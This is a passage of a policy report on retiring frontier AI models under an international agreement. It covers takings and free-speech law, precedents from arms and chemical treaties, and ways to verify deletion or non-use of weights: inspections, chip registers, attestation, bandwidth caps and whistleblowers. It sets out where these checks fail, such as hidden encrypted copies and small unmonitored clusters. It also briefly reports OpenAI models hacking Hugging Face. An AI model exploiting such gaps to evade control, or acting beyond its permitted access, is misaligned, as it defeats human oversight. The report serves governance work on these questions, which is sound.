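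Slide Fire, the main manufacturer of bump stocks, says that it destroyed more than 85,000 of them, each worth between $350 and $1,200, or about $30 million to $102 million in total. In June 2026 a US Court of Federal Claims judge refused to dismiss the company's main claims in *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States*. The judge found that a rule ordering owners to destroy their property can amount to taking it, and that the company could seek compensation for patents the ban had made useless and for the cost of the destruction.

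An AI company could use each of these arguments. The judge cited a Supreme Court decision that the Constitution protects trade secrets, and weights that a company keeps secret would probably qualify, even though they are not patents. Published weights are no longer secret, so Model C's developer would have a weaker case. Customers would also struggle, because courts usually refuse to compensate firms that lose contracts because of a rule aimed at someone else.

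Slide Fire could still lose despite the ruling, because at this stage the judge had to assume that the company's factual claims were true. In August the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit noted in another order, *Modern Sportsman, LLC v. United States* (2026), that claims were still pending. The bump stock rule was also unlawful, and a clear Act of Congress would be easier to defend.

The government's best reply is that it can ban dangerous goods to protect the public without compensating their owners. The same court dismissed the first bump stock claims for that reason in 2019, although the appeals court upheld the result on other grounds. In *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), the Supreme Court let Georgia seize alcohol that a man had bought lawfully before the state banned possession. This argument would fit a model that could help someone build a biological weapon well, but it would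 be harder to apply to a model that merely exceeds a compute limit and has never harmed anyone.

Legislators have sometimes avoided the dispute. When Congress banned new machine guns for private owners in 1986, it exempted those already lawfully held, partly to avoid large compensation payments, according to the June ruling. Britain paid owners when it banned most handguns in 1997.

An AI agreement could reduce the cost of compensating owners by letting them keep some use of their models. Under American law, a rule that wipes out all of a property's value is much more likely to require payment than one that leaves 5% of it. Model A's owner might therefore have a weaker claim if it could still run the model for approved safety research. Its claim would be strongest if it had to destroy the weights.

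### Punishing people for keeping what was lawful

The American Constitution and international human rights law both forbid punishing people for acts that were legal at the time. A ban on possession complies with this rule by punishing people only for keeping the item after the ban starts. The Supreme Court ruled this way in the Georgia case, and Article 28 of the Vienna Convention treats continuing possession the same way.

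A fair ban must still give people notice. Bump stock owners had until 26 March 2019 to comply, and after that a "knowing" violation was a crime, according to the 2021 appeal ruling published by FindLaw. A similar knowledge requirement for AI models would protect an engineer who has forgotten an old backup of Model A. It would also protect many people who hold versions of Model C under other names, since they may not know which model theirs came from. Prosecutors would then find it hard to convict anyone who denied knowing, so a ban on possessing open-weight models would depend mostly on people's willingness to delete them.

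### Published weights and free speech

Developers who publish weights could argue that a ban violates freedom of speech. American courts have accepted that computer code can be speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects the source code of encryption software. Export law also exempts software that is already widely published, partly to protect the free flow of information. Commerce could not easily have used its June directive against an open-weight model.

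The counterargument is that governments can regulate what code does, even if code is also speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. By this reasoning, weights seem easier to regulate than source code, because nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion numbers, although researchers do study weights to understand how models work.

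Courts that apply this test also ask whether a law serves its purpose without restricting much more speech than necessary. If the United States alone banned Model C, a developer could point to copies on servers in dozens of other countries and argue that the ban restricted Americans' speech while achieving little. The government would have a stronger case if those countries had signed the same agreement.

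## How did earlier treaties treat weapons that already existed?

Over the past century, treaties have dealt with existing weapons in four ways. Some let current holders keep their weapons and barred everyone else from getting any. Others lowered the number of weapons allowed, required weapons to be destroyed, or ended production but left existing equipment in use.

| Treaty | Rule for existing stock | Deadline | Amount eliminated |
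|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Keep the named ships, scrap the rest | 6 months to disable, 18 to scrap | Dozens of large warships |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Five states keep nuclear weapons | None | None required |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Destroy, or convert to peaceful use | 9 months | No international count |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Keep using old equipment, end production | CFCs: 1996 in rich countries, 2010 elsewhere | None required |
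| INF Treaty, 1987 | Destroy | 3 years | 2,692 missiles |
| START I, 1991 | Cut to 6,000 warheads each | 7 years | More than 4,000 warheads each |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Destroy | 10 years, extendable to 15 | 72,304 tonnes |

### Freezing the list of holders

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whether a country may have nuclear weapons depends on a single date. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, according to the treaty text on the website of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met this test. Any other country that joins must do without nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its peaceful nuclear material.

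States began signing the treaty on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after the cut-off, so a country could not gain legal status by testing a bomb while diplomats were finishing the text. A backdated cut-off for AI models would likewise remove the reason for a last-minute training run.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave generous terms to the five countries that already had nuclear weapons. Article VI obliges them to negotiate in good faith on disarmament but sets no deadline. The other countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and nearly all of them joined. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, although the five still had their weapons. This is good evidence that countries will accept an agreement that preserves the leaders' advantage, but weaker evidence that they would accept one on AI, because a country that gave up large models would lose a commercial product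 as well as a weapon.

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined but withdrew in 2003, according to the archived US government page *Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*. To withdraw, a party needs only to give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests.

Scher and colleagues note that the NPT generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. But they consider a single superintelligence, built by any country outside the agreement, as dangerous as a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that standard, a treaty with the NPT's record would have failed four times.

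### Lowering a ceiling

The Washington Naval Treaty limited the battleships and other large warships of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. It names 70 ships that they could keep (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922). The United States, the British Empire and Japan had to dispose of all their other large warships, including those under construction, apart from a few that the treaty let them finish.

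The treaty also barred the five powers from building or acquiring a warship of this class above 35,000 tons. Britain's *Hood*, at 41,200 tons, stayed in service because it was on the list. Model A would be in much the same position under MIRI's draft, which would let it stay in use but forbid anyone to build another like it.

The negotiators limited changes to old ships too. Owners could add up to 3,000 tons of protection against air and submarine attack to each ship, but with a few exceptions they could not fit bigger guns or thicker side armour. The allowance was about 9% of the limit for a new ship, similar to MIRI's cap on post-training, which is 10% of its limit for a new model. The naval rule was stricter because it allowed only defensive changes and seems to have capped the total added to each ship, whereas MIRI caps each training run separately. An AI treaty could similarly reserve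 most of its post-training allowance for safety repairs.

Scrapping a ship had two stages. Within six months of the treaty taking effect, the owner had to make the ship useless for war by removing its guns, ammunition, fire-control instruments, radio and other equipment. Within eighteen months, the owner had to sink it, break it up or convert it into a target. Sealing a model's weights at once and deciding later whether to destroy them would follow the same order.

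As an exception, each power could turn two of the condemned ships into aircraft carriers to save money. Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. An exemption that lets an owner reuse a banned system for a permitted purpose can preserve more military value than negotiators expect.

The treaty had no inspectors. Instead, the powers told each other when they started and finished replacement ships and how large the ships were. This was enough because a battleship takes years to build, in a shipyard that foreign observers can watch. The trouble came from a gap in the treaty, which limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers just under the size limit.

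A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, also capped cruisers and removed more of the large ships. It gave owners 18 months to disable those ships and 30 months to scrap them, according to NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936.

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 nuclear warheads on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. The two sides told each other where their weapons were, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Both sides met the final deadline in 2001. But START I counted warheads by assigning an agreed number to each type of missile and bomber, and it didn't require either side to destroy warheads. Either side could remove a missile and keep its warheads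 in storage.

### Requiring destruction

Article II of the Biological Weapons Convention gave each party nine months from the treaty's entry into force in 1975 to destroy its biological weapons or divert them to peaceful purposes. No inspectors checked whether states had complied. A state that suspected another of a violation could ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

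The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

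Of all these cases, biological weapons are the closest to AI. A laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from a small sample, so destroying the stock achieves little if anyone keeps a vial. The equipment also looks much like that of an ordinary vaccine factory. Insiders revealed more about the programme than any treaty procedure did, which supports MIRI's reliance on whistleblowers, but only after more than fifteen years.

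**Medium-range missiles.** The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km within three years of the treaty taking effect. They finished in May 1991, before the deadline. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The INF Treaty's elimination process is the best model of how to check destruction, and Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* describes it in detail. Each side first declared how many missiles and launchers it had at every site, and inspectors visited the sites to check the numbers. The owners then moved the weapons from about 160 places to a few elimination facilities, where they crushed, burned, blew up or cut up the missiles while the other side's inspectors watched and recorded each one.

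Inspectors could also visit declared sites at short notice to look for missiles that should have been removed. Each side could make 20 such visits a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. Once the inspectors named a site, the host had one hour to stop missiles from leaving it. The United States could also station inspectors at the gates of a Soviet missile factory for up to 13 years, according to the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*.

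The INF Treaty's ban on missiles was permanent, but its inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, the 9M729. American officials first raised the matter with Congress in 2011, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, and Russia made accusations of its own. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, six months after the United States gave notice of withdrawal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). An AI agreement meant to last for decades would need inspections that last as long.

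The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids members to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer or use chemical weapons, according to Israel National News. The ban on retaining them covers weapons that already existed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects each member's declared weapons and checks their destruction.

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and gave members ten years to destroy their stockpiles, with extensions to 2012 at the latest. Russia took until 2017 and the United States until 7 July 2023, when it destroyed the last munition in any declared stockpile. OPCW (2023) reported that 72,304 tonnes had been destroyed in total. The convention survived a delay of more than a decade past the final deadline, largely because inspectors could see that destruction was continuing.

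Syria's case shows that verifying destruction proves little when a country's declaration is false. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American airstrikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which were sent abroad for destruction, and reported weapons at 26 locations. The OPCW now suspects about 100 more sites, according to AP (2026).

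Inspectors got proper access only after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. In August they confirmed the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs. But 19 of the 26 questions the OPCW has raised about the original declaration are still open, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

The search continues, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026) reported that in early November a team found what was probably more equipment for making or using chemical weapons. The convention lets any member demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, and MIRI's draft copies this power. No member used it against Assad's government, even though the OPCW doubted Syria's declaration for a decade.

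### Ending production and leaving equipment in use

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer by limiting the production and consumption of chemicals such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. It defines a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Recycled chemicals do not count as new production, so people could keep their old refrigerators and refill them. The negotiators mostly let existing equipment wear out.

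Production of CFCs has almost stopped, with one known lapse. Around 2012, emissions of CFC-11 began to rise although reported production was close to zero. Scientists discovered the rise by measuring the air at remote stations and traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese government acted. Anyone with the right instruments could have detected this violation, because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere.

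The protocol is also a precedent for controlling private companies by treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban the chemicals in the United States, and passed a law in 1998 requiring American companies to obey the chemical weapons treaty.

### Reconstructing what South Africa had made

South Africa completed its first nuclear device in 1979, too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so it could join the treaty only without its weapons. In February 1990 the president ordered the dismantling of six finished devices and an unfinished seventh. The country joined the treaty in July 1991 but did not disclose its weapons programme until March 1993.

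The inspectors therefore had to assess bombs that no longer existed. Their report, *The Denuclearization of Africa* (IAEA, 1993), explains how they checked whether South Africa had hidden any highly enriched uranium, the material in the bombs' cores.

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that these bombs need. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a product with more uranium-235 and waste with less. The process does not create or destroy any, so

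uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the product + uranium-235 in the waste.

If the recorded product and waste contain less than the feed did, the owner may have hidden some of the product.

The calculation is very sensitive to small errors. Suppose a plant takes in 100 tonnes of uranium that is 0.711% uranium-235 and turns it into about 458 kg of 90% product, leaving 0.30% waste. If the waste were really 0.29%, the plant would have made about 469 kg, so a measurement error of 0.01 percentage points would hide 11 kg of bomb material.

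The inspectors' first calculations showed a gap between South Africa's declaration and what the plant could have produced. They then reviewed thousands of operating records, including those from periods when the plant was shut down, and technical reports on chemical losses specific to its design. With these they could explain enough of the gap to find it "reasonable to conclude" that the declaration was consistent with the plant's possible output. In September 1993 they were still working on a similar gap at a second plant, which made uranium for reactors.

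South Africa had destroyed most of the classified documents the day before the president announced the programme. There were no records of how it had taken apart the first device, and only short handwritten lists for the others. Inspectors matched the serial numbers on surviving parts against the logbooks from the weapons' construction. This method worked because the government, unlike Assad's in Syria, opened every site the inspectors asked to see.

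Inspectors could attempt a similar calculation for AI training by comparing the operations that a company's chips could have performed with the jobs in its records. Small errors would matter here too. For 100,000 H100s running at half speed for 60 days, a 1% error would amount to 2.6 x 10^24 FLOP, more than twice MIRI's limit for a new model. At best, the method would reveal a secret training run but not a secret copy of a model, because copying takes no measurable amount of training computation.

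The IAEA team also had to decide what counted as destruction. One of its tests was whether restoring a part would be faster or cheaper than designing or building a new one. The team applied a similar standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests. Workers filled the shafts with sand and concrete.

An AI agreement could use this test instead of vague words such as "easily". A model would count as destroyed only if restoring it would cost at least as much as training it again. Deleting the weights would meet the test if no copy or recent checkpoint survived. Unlearning that 200 training steps can reverse would fall far short.

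### How far the comparison holds for model weights

Scher and colleagues caution that precedent shows governments can carry out such a plan, but not that the plan will work. To argue that it will work, they rely on reasons specific to AI. Their caution is sensible, because most of the successes above depended on physical features that model weights lack.

Missiles and ships can be counted, and destroying one leaves the owner with one fewer. If the Soviet Union had hidden one of its 1,846 missiles, it would have kept about 0.05% of the force, whereas an owner who deleted 40 copies of Model A in front of inspectors and hid one would still have the whole model.

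An inventory of model weights is therefore less useful than an inventory of missiles. A company can declare its models as easily as the Soviet Union declared its missiles, but, at least for a model that is dangerous in anyone's hands, a declaration that omits one copy is as useless as one that omits them all.

Witnessed destruction has the same limit, because inspectors who watched a company wipe its drives would learn nothing about drives elsewhere. The INF inspectors could also rely on missiles staying at a site for the few hours it took to get there, but a connection of 10 gigabits a second could send Model A's 2 terabytes of weights abroad in under half an hour.

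Old weapons also deteriorate. Ships rust and chemical agents break down, but a stored AI model keeps its abilities if someone occasionally copies it to a new drive.

The comparison is much stronger for production, because inspectors can watch the chips that large training runs need, just as they can watch missile factories and enrichment plants. The INF Treaty also supports this approach. Richter notes that it had no rules for counting or dismantling nuclear warheads. Negotiators controlled the large delivery systems instead of the small warheads, and MIRI's focus on chips follows similar reasoning. The parallel is weaker for running models, because a modest number of chips is enough to run a few copies, while a warhead is of limited use without a missile.

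There is less precedent for banning something before anyone has built it. Scher and colleagues cite the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which forbids states to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. But its text does not prohibit developing or keeping such lasers, so it is narrower than a ban on developing superintelligence.

The length of negotiations also matters more for AI. The naval powers agreed on their treaty in under three months, but the INF Treaty took about six years from the decision to start formal talks, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet Union walked out. The missiles' range didn't change in that time. If the computation needed to train a given model falls threefold each year, it would fall about 700-fold in six years, and a computation limit the parties chose at the start would be far too high by the end.

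Model A is the easier case, because one company holds it and a treaty could name it, as the Washington treaty named ships. For Model C, which thousands of people may hold, the nearest precedent is the Montreal Protocol. Governments controlled a small number of chemical producers rather than trying to collect every old refrigerator. But unlike a refrigerator, which eventually breaks down, a copy of Model C could still work in thirty years.

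## Could anyone verify that a model has been retired?

A company that announces a model's retirement may mean that no copy of the weights exists, or only that nobody is running a copy at scale. Inspectors have a realistic chance of checking whether anyone is running the model at scale, but almost no chance of proving that every copy is gone.

Public statements about retiring a model often leave open whether the developer deleted the weights or only stopped using the model. After OpenAI's models hacked the startup Hugging Face in 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the rogue model had been "deactivated permanently", according to a reporter's notes quoted by thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. That wording means the model is no longer in use, but leaves open whether OpenAI kept the weights. Outsiders could not check either point.

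### Why nobody can prove that every copy is gone

Suppose again that Model A has a trillion weights. Stored as 8-bit numbers, a common format for running models, they take up one terabyte.

Suppose that Model A's owner declares 10,000 drives, and inspectors choose 500 at random and read each one completely. If one drive holds a hidden copy, the chance that the inspectors chose it is 5%. They would have to read 9,500 drives to raise the chance to 95%.

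Random inspection works much better against large hidden stocks. If the owner had hidden copies on 59 drives, the same 500 inspections would find at least one of them about 95% of the time. But the owner needs to hide only one copy, perhaps with a spare.

Even 5% is optimistic, because that figure holds only if inspectors would recognise the weights and the hidden drive is one of the 10,000. An encrypted file looks like random data to anyone without the key, and inspectors would have no chance of finding a drive stored elsewhere, such as in a safe in another city.

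Cryptographers have a way to show that a particular device has been erased. The inspector fills the device to capacity with fresh random data, then asks for a value that the device can compute only if it still holds all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a drive that answers correctly has no room left for the weights. The inspector has to know the drive's true capacity and cut it off from any other machine that could store the data on its behalf. Model A's owner could use this method to prove that the declared drives held no copy of the weights, but the inspector could not test drives that the owner hadn't declared.

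Other cryptographic proofs have the same limit. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way for someone with a private copy of a model to prove that they have applied an agreed unlearning step to it. The proof is "zero-knowledge", meaning that the checker can confirm the calculation was correct without seeing the weights. But the holder may still have the old file, and the paper puts the physical deletion of earlier weights out of scope. It suggests instead requiring a valid proof for each update or use, which controls what people run but not what they have stored.

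Giving the weights to a custodian does not avoid the problem either. The custodian can confirm that the file is genuine by running the model and comparing its answers with old records, but this would not show that no other copies exist.

The owner could still give inspectors good grounds to believe that the known copies were the only ones if the weights had stayed in one building since training, with every copy logged and outgoing data tightly limited. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart consider this the most promising way to know about every running copy of a model. They expect that making such security strong enough would take one to five years, because it has to hold even against the government of the country where the data centre stands.

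These controls provide evidence only from the day they start. Model A existed before the agreement, so for part of its history, verifiers would have to rely on company records that no outsider was checking at the time. Negotiators could shorten that period by asking companies to confine their largest models to a few sites as soon as talks begin, long before anyone decides which models to retire.

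### Checking that nobody runs the model at scale

Running a model for many users takes a lot of hardware, and inspectors can look for hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, studied how states could check activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They divide the job into four tasks:

- confirm that operators describe their declared work accurately;
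- confirm that the declared work is allowed;
- confirm that the declared chips are not doing other work as well;
- confirm that nobody has a large undeclared cluster.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so on the task that inspectors do worst. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations in three of the tasks but only 30% in the fourth, the agreement's detection rate would be close to 30%.

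Inspectors would start by finding the chips. MIRI's draft would require states to update their registers of large clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 plants made the most advanced ones when Scher and Thiergart wrote.

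Chips might eventually report their own location. Servers around the world would send a chip a signal, and its response time would set a maximum distance from each server. The chip would sign its response with a secret key. The scheme would depend on protecting that key, because a machine with a stolen key could respond in the chip's place.

#### Declaring the work and re-running a sample

The operator of each large cluster would then declare which models, data and code it had run. To check the declarations, inspectors would choose some jobs at random and repeat them in a small data centre that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting side provides and guards the computers, while the inspected side controls what leaves the building. Only a short result, such as whether the outputs match, has to leave.

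Sampling works here because an operator that uses a retired model at scale commits many violations. Suppose an operator declares a million jobs, and 1% of them ran Model A under another model's name. If a random sample of 300 jobs is re-run, the chance that it includes at least one false declaration is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. If only 100 of the million jobs were falsely declared, the chance would fall to about 3%.

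A re-run does not always give a clear answer. The same model can produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, so inspectors would have to accept some variation. An operator might also invent records that pass the check, so Baker and colleagues want further tests to detect them. Human inspectors cannot forget the customer data they see. AI agents could do some of the checking and then have their memory wiped, although nobody yet knows when they will be reliable enough.

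Inspectors would also have to look for undeclared work. They could estimate the chips' total work from power meters and other sensors, then subtract the declared jobs. The estimate would be rough, partly because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a training run that needs 10^25 operations in theory but takes 1.5 x 10^25 in practice. In a facility with 100,000 H100s, an unexplained 1% of the computation would be enough to run about 1,000 agents on Model A.

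#### Identifying the model

Retirement is harder to verify than a ban on training because inspectors would need to know which model is on the chips, and some of the simplest tools detect or restrict only the kind of work the chips do. Slow connections between chips, for example, would block large training runs but allow inference on retired and lawful models alike. Two models of the same size and design probably draw about the same power, so power readings might not tell them apart.

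Inspectors could compare the hashes of weight files with a list of permitted hashes. They would treat any large model not on the list as a violation until the operator explained where it came from, so operators would have to register every new version of a lawful model before using it. A list of forbidden hashes would be almost useless, because an operator could change a file's hash by altering the weights slightly.

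Secure hardware could automate this check. As a chip loads a model, it would compute the hash of the weights and the code and sign the result with its own key, a process called attestation. Inspectors would compare the signed hash with the list without seeing the weights. In a stricter version, chips would run only what an international authority had approved.

Some of this technology exists. According to Baker and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute used it in a pilot to run confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy technology. But when Scher and Thiergart wrote, Nvidia's version on the H100 worked only with a single chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so Model A would need at least 13 of them just to hold its weights as 8-bit numbers.

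The pilot's partners also wanted it to work, whereas an agreement has to allow for a government that is trying to defeat the check on computers in its own territory. The record so far is not encouraging. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that researchers found 55 flaws in Intel's and AMD's security features of this kind in 2024.

#### Limiting the data that leaves

A data centre that serves a text model to customers sends out text, which takes up very little space. On the earlier assumption of 50 tokens a second for each chip, 10,000 H100s running Model A would produce about 500,000 tokens, or roughly 2 megabytes, a second. If inspectors limited the building's outgoing traffic to that rate, sending out the one-terabyte file of weights would take almost six days even if the operator stopped serving customers. If the weights took up only 1% of the traffic, it would take about 19 months.

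Such a limit would suit a model that an agreement exempts for a few years and then retires. Inspectors could install it on the first day and watch for unusual traffic until the deadline. It would not stop someone from carrying out a drive, so the site would need searches and cameras too. A limit this tight would also be inconvenient for a model that produces images or video.

### What people could reveal

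Employees could also provide evidence. Baker and colleagues propose showing them a confidential version of their employer's declaration, so that they can tell if it is false. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, because a government that wanted to silence them could block other channels. MIRI's draft would have states offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and would cancel any contract terms that forbid whistleblowers to speak.

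These measures are more useful when more people know about a violation. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 names 287 contributors. If each had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99^287, or about 94%. If only three people know about a hidden drive, the same assumption gives a 3% chance. Whistleblowers are therefore much more likely to expose a model running secretly on thousands of chips than a copy hidden on a drive.

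AI agents may leave fewer people who could report a violation, though Baker and colleagues point out that building and maintaining data centres would still require human staff.

Interviews can reveal violations too, if people who are hiding something contradict one another. The questions would have to come from an agreed list, since an open interview with a leading engineer could be used to steal trade secrets. More reliable lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

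A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection. Under MIRI's draft, the accused state would have to give access within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. That is probably quick enough to catch a large cluster, because moving thousands of chips is hard to hide, but it is far too slow to catch a model file.

The draft also requires consensus in its Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Read literally, this requirement would let either country block an inspection of its own territory. A better rule would exclude the accused state from the vote. It could also treat a refusal of access as evidence of a violation, as Baker and colleagues note is done in nuclear non-proliferation.

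Inspectors will more often find ambiguous evidence, such as a sensor reading that doesn't match a declaration, than conclusive evidence. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond in increasingly severe steps, first asking for an explanation, then investigating further, then demanding closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown of the cluster.

### Which methods are ready?

Scher and Thiergart rated the feasibility of dozens of methods and estimated how long each would take to develop. The table shows how some of these methods would apply to a retired model.

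| Method | What it could help to show | Feasibility | Development time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Where anyone could run the model at scale | High | Under 1 year |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Whether staff know of hidden use | High | Under 1 year |
| Chips that report their location | That chips have not moved to a secret site | High | 2–4 years |
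| Re-running a sample of jobs | Whether operators declared the right model | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Which model the chips ran | Medium | 1–4 years |
| Keeping weights inside a few data centres | That no copy has left since the controls began | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Restricting nearly all AI chips to approved models | That no large operator runs the model | Medium | 2–6 years |

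The methods that are ready now rely more on people and access than on technology. States could count chips, install cameras and interview staff within months if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Scher and Thiergart stress that access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. For example, an inspector who is allowed to read the code on a cluster does not need a secure chip to identify the model, but few governments would want a rival's inspector reading that code.

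In 2025, Baker and colleagues described six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually be confident in such a system. But they judged that the technical layers need substantial further research, without which a determined government could probably get round them. They thought the layers that rely on people could start with little preparation.

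The cost of verification depends on whether existing chips must be replaced. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and companies have bought many more chips since. It would be cheaper to put each server in a tamper-proof box with a small secure processor that monitors the AI chips and disables them if somebody opens the box. Scher and Thiergart expect a version of this to take one to two years to develop, plus about a year to produce and install the boxes. In 2024 one fund granted $4.1 million for research on the approach.

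Estimates of one to five years count from the start of serious work. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no significant progress on secure chips since an earlier study estimated that the best versions were two to five years away. If governments wait until negotiations start to begin this work, they may have to rely on inspectors and staff reports for years.

### Below sixteen chips

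MIRI's draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. That limit suits a ban on training but not retirement, because 16 H100s have enough memory to run Model A. They have 16 x 80 = 1,280 gigabytes, and the model's weights would take up 1,000 gigabytes as 8-bit numbers, leaving 280 for the computation.

The draft also measures clusters by speed, not by memory. Nvidia's H200 performs about as many operations a second as the H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen H200s together have 2,256 gigabytes, enough for the more precise 16-bit version of the model.

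Scher and colleagues say that the limit might have to fall, for example to eight H100s. But eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a 4-bit copy of Model A, which takes up 500. Barnett's idea of capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, meant to guard against scattered training, would suit retirement better. But any cap low enough to exclude Model A in every format would also affect universities and small firms that use lawful models on similar equipment.

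The gap is least serious if an agreement retires Model A to stop it from automating AI research. Each unmonitored cluster could run about 16 agents, so matching the 30,000 agents that Anthropic had at work would take 1,875 clusters. At the 2025 price of $500,000 each, these would cost about $940 million. The draft would have states make reasonable efforts to track chip sales. Purchases on that scale would be hard to miss, and so would the hundreds of people needed to install and run the machines.

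The gap is much more serious if a model was retired for something that a few copies can do, such as designing a weapon or breaking into a power company. Baker and colleagues limited their study to large-scale use and acknowledge that a leading model may be dangerous even in small numbers. They think small-scale use would probably fall within the margin of error of power sensors and involve too few people for whistleblowers to be reliable.

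Secure chips and devices that read the traffic between chips might detect small-scale use of a retired model. In one design, companies would keep the weights encrypted, and only monitored chips would have the key. This could work for a model that a company encrypts as soon as training ends, but it would not help with an unencrypted copy that somebody made earlier.

Scher and Thiergart roughly estimate that keeping a model off unapproved hardware might be feasible, but very difficult, if the model needed more than about 64 leading chips. They consider this infeasible for a model that could run on consumer hardware. Model A, which needs 13 to 16 chips, falls between these cases.

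A hidden copy could also serve as a reserve for a state that plans to leave the agreement. Its value depends on how many chips the state has. By the earlier estimate, a country with 100,000 H100s could retrain Model A in about 12 days, so keeping a copy would save it little time. A country with 1,000 H100s would save more than three years. States with little hardware therefore have the strongest reason to hide or steal the weights, and inspectors who watch only the largest data centres would overlook those states.

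### Models that anyone can download

Model C's developer could not recall the published copies, even if ordered to. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on how to test anonymity under European data protection guidelines, also treats weights shared only with a known partner as impossible to withdraw. Any assessment of a released model therefore depends on evidence from before the release. Some institutions already review models trained on sensitive data before letting them leave a controlled environment. An agreement could require a similar review for dangerous abilities before publication, the last point at which a refusal would be fully effective.

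A US bill that would give the government an off switch for AI reflects this limit. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House in 2026. It would require large providers to be able to stop running a model or cut off customers' access, with fines of up to about $20 million a day. According to thezvi, the bill covers only models that a company hosts, and an open-weight model "cannot have a kill switch".

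Governments can still control how easy the model is to obtain. Most people download open-weight models from a few large sites, and Hugging Face alone had 8 million users in April 2025. Ordering those sites to remove Model C would stop most casual downloads and make modified versions harder to find, but it would not delete existing copies. If 100,000 people had downloaded the model and 99% of them deleted it on request, 1,000 people would still have it, and any of them could publish it again.

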